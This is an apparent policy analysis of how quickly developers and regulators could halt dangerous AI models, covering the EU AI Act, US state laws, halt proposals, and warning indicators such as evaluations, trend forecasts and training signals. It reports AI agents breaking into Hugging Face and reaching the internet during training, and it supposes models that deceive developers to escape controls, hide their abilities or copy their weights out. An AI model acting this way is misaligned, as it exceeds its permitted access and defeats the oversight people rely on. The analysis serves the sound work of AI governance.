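The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines shorten the time before officials learn of harm, but a developer may still overlook the first signs for weeks.

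Some of the code's other requirements could give earlier notice. Developers must run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. An official who received such an estimate could prepare an evaluation before the model existed.

### The first European test

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information 35 days later, although it had no enforcement powers for the first 13 of those days. The requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU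 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

By mid-October, 86 days after the discovery, the reported steps were still requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient. This suggests how long the ordinary route takes when nobody treats the matter as urgent. It is a poor guide to how fast the Commission could act in an emergency, because OpenAI had already moved to shut the attack down.

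### Released models and training runs

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this exclusion is a serious gap, because OpenAI was still testing the model that broke into Hugging Face and had not released it.

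However, the EU's AI Act might already cover a powerful model that its developer uses only internally, for example to write software. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

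The Act is harder to apply to a model still in training. The Code of Practice asks developers to manage risks throughout development, so reports may cover this period. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. The Commission could try to demand a pause in training to reduce the risk from a model already on sale, though a court might reject that reading of the Act. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet during training, and a regulator with power only over released models could not have ordered OpenAI to stop that run.

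### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

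The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or injury. If no one is killed or injured, a model's behaviour counts mainly when the model deceives its developer to escape controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. An agent that hacked another company without deceiving its developer might not qualify, but the European code would require a report within five days.

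New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting time to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The final version dropped the legislature's original ban on developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Both states rely on fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets an official order a developer to withdraw a model or stop training one. Huxiu adds that development as well as deployment can trigger an Illinois law, and that yearly outside audits are one way state laws indirectly supervise training. A yearly audit could miss a three-month training run altogether.

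An official can still ask a court for an order under other laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, did so on 28 September 2026 in a state court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). He asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails while the case continues (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Such an order would cover training, but the timing depends on the judge, and OpenAI could appeal.

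A federal order has taken effect much faster. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models about seven hours after the federal government ordered it to cut off foreign users. The order concerned access to released models, and the seven hours exclude the time officials spent deciding to issue it.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six developers signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

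| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

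The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An incident of this kind occurred in the summer, and the controls could help companies notice the next one sooner. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord does not let the government stop a model if they find a problem.

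Most of these measures improve what officials or companies know. Far fewer let anyone order a halt.

| Measure | Speeds up information | Allows someone to order a halt | Halt could reach training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, in the EU market | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | – |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | – |
| White House accord | Mainly inside companies | No | – |
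| Florida's court request | No | Only if the judge agrees | Yes, as requested |
| Federal order of June 2026 | No | Yes | No |

Better information might be enough for a hazard that grows over years, because legislators could pass a new law after the first reports. But if a model becomes dangerous within weeks, officials need to already have the power to halt it.

### Proposals for shortening the lag

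More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter implies that governments have to build the ability to slow development in advance. Without tools to check what other developers are doing, each country would have reason to suspect that the others were continuing.

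Amodei's more specific plan of November 2026 would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These measures affect different parts of the timetable. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see the evidence directly, which would save most of the time that European officials now spend requesting documents and access. A power to block training would close the gap in the EU and state laws. The wait would give a regulator more time to act before the new model can speed up research, though it would not make the regulator faster. In the invented European timetable, the withdrawal request came on day 63. A 60-day wait would have ended three days too early, and a 90-day wait would have left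 27 days to spare. Both results assume that the alarm comes on the first day of the wait. An alarm on day 40 of a 90-day wait would leave only 50 days.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry that steers regulation to its own advantage. The concern is reasonable, because resident evaluators and outside tests would burden a small developer more than Anthropic, and the established companies would have the most influence over the standards. The wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up.

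The delay would depend largely on which developers the law covered. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that its systemic-risk rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold, 10²⁵ calculations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. A low threshold would burden small developers and leave a regulator with fewer staff for each case. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster recruitment and higher pay. More evaluators would shorten the lag without any new legal power.

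Others consider Amodei's plan far too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to be catastrophic, wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), governments would need to know where advanced chips are, inspect the data centres that house them and oversee the factories that make them. A 2025 draft treaty by MIRI researchers would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a leading AI chip of 2023.

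The strongest reason to build this capacity is that a legal order is useless if nobody can tell whether developers are obeying it. A government could also build the capacity without using it, much as a town can build spare water-treatment capacity before its lake's water quality declines. But the drawbacks are considerable. Inspectors would gain extensive access to private computing, a government could misuse the power against companies it disliked, and a worldwide ban would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. A fixed limit on training calculations would also become less effective as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

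Amodei considers a general halt infeasible, and at present he is probably right. Tracking chips and negotiating inspections would take years, so a government that waited for a clear alarm before starting that work could legally order a halt long before it could enforce one.

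## How much notice could AI indicators give, and would it be enough?

A developer that tests its models with a safety margin could get roughly three to nine months' notice of a dangerous ability, minus the time between tests. Withdrawing a hosted model or stopping a training run usually takes hours or days, so the developer would have enough time, but a regulator following an ordinary procedure might not. Forecasts from trends can give more notice, but the notice from one prominent forecast shrank by about a year in three months. Signals during training might give hours or days of notice, though researchers have barely tested them on dangerous behaviour. Monitoring after release mostly gives warning once harm has begun.

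### How a safety margin works

Developers use capability evaluations to test whether a model can, for example, help with a serious cyberattack or do the work of an AI researcher. A model that passes already has the ability, so a test set at the dangerous level gives no lead time. Developers therefore set the alarm at a lower level of capability. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, and the lead time is how long progress takes to cross it.

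Google DeepMind (2024) called such tests "early warning evaluations" and planned to run them often enough to give notice before a model reached a dangerous level. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the margin between the threshold and the critical level has to cover the progress Google expects between assessments.

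Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It checks later versions less thoroughly, but repeats the full assessment if they have become capable enough that the earlier safety judgement may no longer hold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but the company also has a commercial reason to move it when a product is waiting for release.

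The framework lets Google wait until a model reaches the critical level before choosing specific safeguards, by which time no notice is left. Google also doesn't have to stop training after an alert. For models that could automate AI research, it requires deployment safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. The 2024 framework was somewhat stricter. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or add other protections.

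### Turning a margin into months

Effective compute combines the calculations used in training with the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs half the calculations to produce an equally capable model, it doubles effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so a lead of a factor k lasts until gᵗ = k, which gives

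t = ln k / ln g

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gives a historical example of how large k can be. Some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear quite suddenly in larger ones. Snell's group gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They measured how the point of appearance shifted with the amount of extra training, then extrapolated to a model with none. In some cases, they could anticipate an ability across a fourfold gap in compute. They tested abilities that larger models were already known to have, so the result does not show that the method would work for a dangerous ability nobody has seen yet.

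*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency alone improves about sixfold a year. If we assume that hardware compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 24-fold a year. The last column below shows what happens if progress runs at twice that pace.

| Margin (k) | Sixfold growth | 24-fold growth | Twice the 24-fold pace |
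|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 | 9.3 months | 5.2 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |

The doubling is plausible. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

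Counting only hardware would overestimate the notice. If training calculations grow fourfold a year, a fourfold margin appears to last a year, but better algorithms cut that to about five months. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not rely on the hardware figure either.

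### The time between tests

A model can pass the alarm level the day after a test, and the developer may not find out until the next one. If effective compute grows by a factor m between tests, the shortest notice is

(ln k − ln m) / ln g

Anthropic's earlier policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. With m = 4, a fourfold margin does not guarantee any notice. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. With m = 2, the same margin guarantees 2.6 months' notice if compute grows 24-fold a year.

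Both companies have since replaced these rules. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties its tests to deployments, including external releases of frontier models and internal use of agents that substantially advance the frontier. Neither schedule limits how much progress can happen between tests. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it rises nearly fivefold in six months, so a developer that tested only twice a year would need a margin of about 11-fold to guarantee three months' notice. Companies also test new models before release, which shortens the gap between tests.

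Progress also comes in jumps. On Anthropic's own capability index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. That is about five months of extra progress, which at 24-fold annual growth would use up the whole fourfold margin. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend. Allowing for another jump that large would mean more false alarms, since most models would not make one.

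These figures are calculated from assumed margins and growth rates. No developer has shown, over a series of models, how many months passed between an alert and the dangerous ability it was meant to predict.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Forecasters can also extend a trend to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. METR's best-known trend is the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first found that this horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

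*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours.

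| Horizon reached | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (about a month's work) | 14 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a year's work) | 40 months | 20 months | 6 months |

The last column follows a thought experiment in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Mythos Preview. If the horizon had started at 87 hours and doubled every month, it would have passed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of work, by the end of 2026. The analysis called this unlikely, and METR's November figure of about a week is far below it, so extrapolating from a short burst of progress can raise an alarm years too early.

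Forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, expected the horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours, a working week. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

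The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steady trend need not mean steady progress in ability.

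The relationship between the horizon and danger is also unclear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. A fishery manager in the same position would know how fast fishing was increasing but have no estimate of the level of fishing at which the stock collapses.

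Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend greatly overstates what models do in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons projected from capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend later, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be longer. The gap is a good reason to doubt dates taken directly from the chart, but it is less reassuring about dangers, such as a model finding a software flaw, that don't depend on long, messy projects.

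### How far a forecast can move

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* and has since revised its expectations several times.

| Date in 2026 | What the group reported |
|---|---|
| February | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*; by July, new data had raised this to about 75% |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's central date for AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
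| August | Forecasts became only slightly shorter |
| November | AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had placed five months later |

The first row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and the second from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's findings implied that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

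In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, about 28 months away. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027, at most about 14 months away, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The expected notice had shrunk by about 14 months in three months. A government that had planned a two-year programme in August based on that month's forecast would have learned in November that the programme would probably finish too late.

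The new date could also be wrong. The group's different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 using much the same evidence, and their biggest reason for revising was METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April, so acceleration is fairly well supported, but this finding does not give a date.

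### Signals during training

Developers continuously measure loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text or code it has not seen. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If developers had agreed to stop when loss fell by another 0.1, they would have had four and a half years' notice at the old rate but less than eight months' at the new one.

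OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits of roughly this kind, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it misses anything a model gains later in reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. An alarm based on loss would have given no warning of the large gains in reasoning during those years.

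Developers could also evade a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinitely bad loss but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because it would slow development and because developers could improve the rule later.

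Loss does not show when a particular behaviour is about to appear, so researchers need another signal that changes before the behaviour does. The clearest example comes from a small experiment. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a tiny model trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The model first memorised the examples, then suddenly learned to solve new ones. Nanda's group worked out how the finished model did the sums and measured how much of that mechanism was present throughout training. The mechanism began to form after about 1,400 steps, but performance on new problems started to improve sharply only after about 9,400, a lead of about 8,000 steps. However, the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the finished model.

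Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, studied a more worrying change, in which a language model trained on narrowly harmful examples can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In their experiments, the size of the training updates peaked before the model's behaviour changed. A developer could use the peak as an alarm, but could recognise it only once the updates began to shrink, and harmless events may also cause peaks. Nobody has established how often such alarms would be correct in a frontier model.

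If a 90-day run has 100,000 steps, each step takes about 78 seconds, and a signal 1,000 steps ahead gives about 22 hours' notice. Stopping by hand took OpenAI about two and a half hours in September 2026, or about 116 steps at this rate. A developer would therefore have enough time to stop the run even if the automatic stop failed. The signal would be useless to a regulator unless the regulator had already approved an automatic stopping rule.

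### Monitoring after release

Monitoring detects behaviour rather than predicting it, so its alarms tend to come after the first harm. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy three days into the rollout. In the September incident, the alarm came 12 minutes after the agent's first contact with the outside.

A late alarm can still be useful if harm builds up slowly. A model that gives flattering answers affects more people each day, so withdrawing it on day five prevents most of the harm that a year of use would have caused. A late alarm is less useful when a model's weights are stolen, because the damage may be complete within hours.

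Monitoring one model could also give notice about the next. People who misuse one model clumsily may do it competently with its successor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so an incident on Opus 4.5's first day would have given only that much notice. Google feeds what it learns from monitoring back into its tests and safeguards. This kind of warning depends on small incidents preceding large ones, which is a reasonable assumption for misuse but untested for a model that hides its abilities.

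### Which notices match which lags

The table compares these notice periods with the intervention lags of developers and regulators. For evaluations and trends, the notice period ends when a model reaches the dangerous level. For training signals, it ends when the behaviour changes, and for monitoring, when the first harm occurs.

| Indicator | Notice | Developer's halt (minutes to weeks) | Regulator's emergency order (days to weeks, estimated) | Regulator's ordinary procedure (months, estimated) |
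|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with a fourfold margin | 2.6 to 9.3 months, minus the time between tests | Matches if tests are frequent | Matches if the developer shares the alert promptly | Borderline |
| Extrapolated trend | Months to years, with a very uncertain date | Matches, but too vague to justify a halt | Useful for preparing an order | Matches only if officials act on the forecast |
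| Signal during training | About a day in the example | Matches if the signal is real | Too short | Too short |
| Monitoring after release | Usually none | Can only limit further harm | Can only limit further harm | Too late for fast harm |

In the borderline case, with a fourfold margin, 24-fold growth and a test at every doubling of effective compute, the shortest notice is about 80 days. In the invented European timetable, the Commission requests a withdrawal on day 63 and on day 84 can fine a developer that refuses, so only the request comes in time. If progress runs twice as fast, the notice shrinks to 40 days and neither comes in time. Testing twice as often would not fully solve this, because at that pace the whole margin would last only 80 days.

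A warning may still fail even if it comes early enough to allow for the time needed to intervene. A regulator has to receive the warning and have the power to act on it, and the EU's emergency power depends on a likely breach of the law. If a model's weights are going to be released, every warning has to come before publication, so only evaluations, forecasts and signals during training can help. Even these have to account for what people will be able to do with the model years later.

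### How far the ecological comparison holds

A hosted model resembles angling in the Wisconsin fishery, where a fairly late warning may be enough, while released weights resemble a slow driver such as farm runoff. Unused progress in AI methods can also build up, like phosphorus stored in soil. Larsen and colleagues describe how this happens if developers agree to stop at a given level of capability but keep improving their methods. Once one of them breaks the agreement, or someone steals the methods, capabilities can rise very quickly.

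The comparison with ecosystems fails on thresholds, because nobody has established that AI has the ecological kind. People set a critical capability level where they think harm becomes likely, and a model can cross it without changing abruptly. Critical slowing down also requires a stable state to return to, which AI progress lacks, so there is no reason to expect variance or autocorrelation in test scores to rise before a dangerous ability appears.

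The best candidate for a real threshold is feedback in AI research. Let A be the quality of AI software. If better AI speeds up research, and each advance makes the next one harder to find, a simple model gives

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ − β)

λ measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, β measures how quickly new advances get harder, and c sets the overall pace. Growth slows down if λ is smaller than β and speeds up if λ is larger, in which case a fixed safety margin gives less and less time. With λ − β = 0.5, for example, the growth rate doubles every time A quadruples. The threshold at λ = β differs from a lake's, which marks the loss of a stable state. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that observation is not a measurement of λ or β.

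Without a known threshold, developers also cannot calculate how far or how long an AI system could safely exceed it. The modeled fishery could spend years past its threshold and recover because fish populations change slowly. An AI model that briefly exceeds a safe level might do nothing harmful, or it might copy its weights to an outside server on the first day. Comparing lead time with lag is still useful because it requires only an event to avoid and an action that takes time.

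### Is gradual deployment warning enough?

The case for relying on gradual deployment is that developers release models in a series, so society meets weaker versions of each danger first. The length of tasks that models can complete has risen fairly regularly, from minutes to about a week, and several groups track it publicly. Performance on real work seems to lag well behind benchmark scores, and Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work that depends on judgement. Developers can withdraw hosted models within hours. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, people can correct a mistake before the next model makes it worse.

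This argument is strongest for misuse of hosted models, where incidents are visible and a halt is quick. It is weaker if each release is a large jump, as Mythos Preview was, or if the danger arises before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included a model OpenAI had not released. AI that speeds up research does so inside the company first, and the public sees the effects only in later models.

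Outsiders also learn about internal progress late. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster around February 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until November, so nobody outside could act on them for about nine months. A fourfold margin lasts about that long at sixfold annual growth, and less at 24-fold. Tests may also become less precise when they matter most, because long tasks are expensive to create and few people can complete them for comparison.

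On this evidence, gradual deployment probably gives enough notice for a developer to correct faults in a hosted model, but not for a regulator that starts preparing only after an incident, or for anyone once the weights are public. Faster disclosure would help the regulator most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. These measure the driver, so they could change before any released model looked dangerous. Their value as a warning depends on how soon companies publish them. For example, monthly figures from OpenAI could have revealed the faster fall in loss by the spring.
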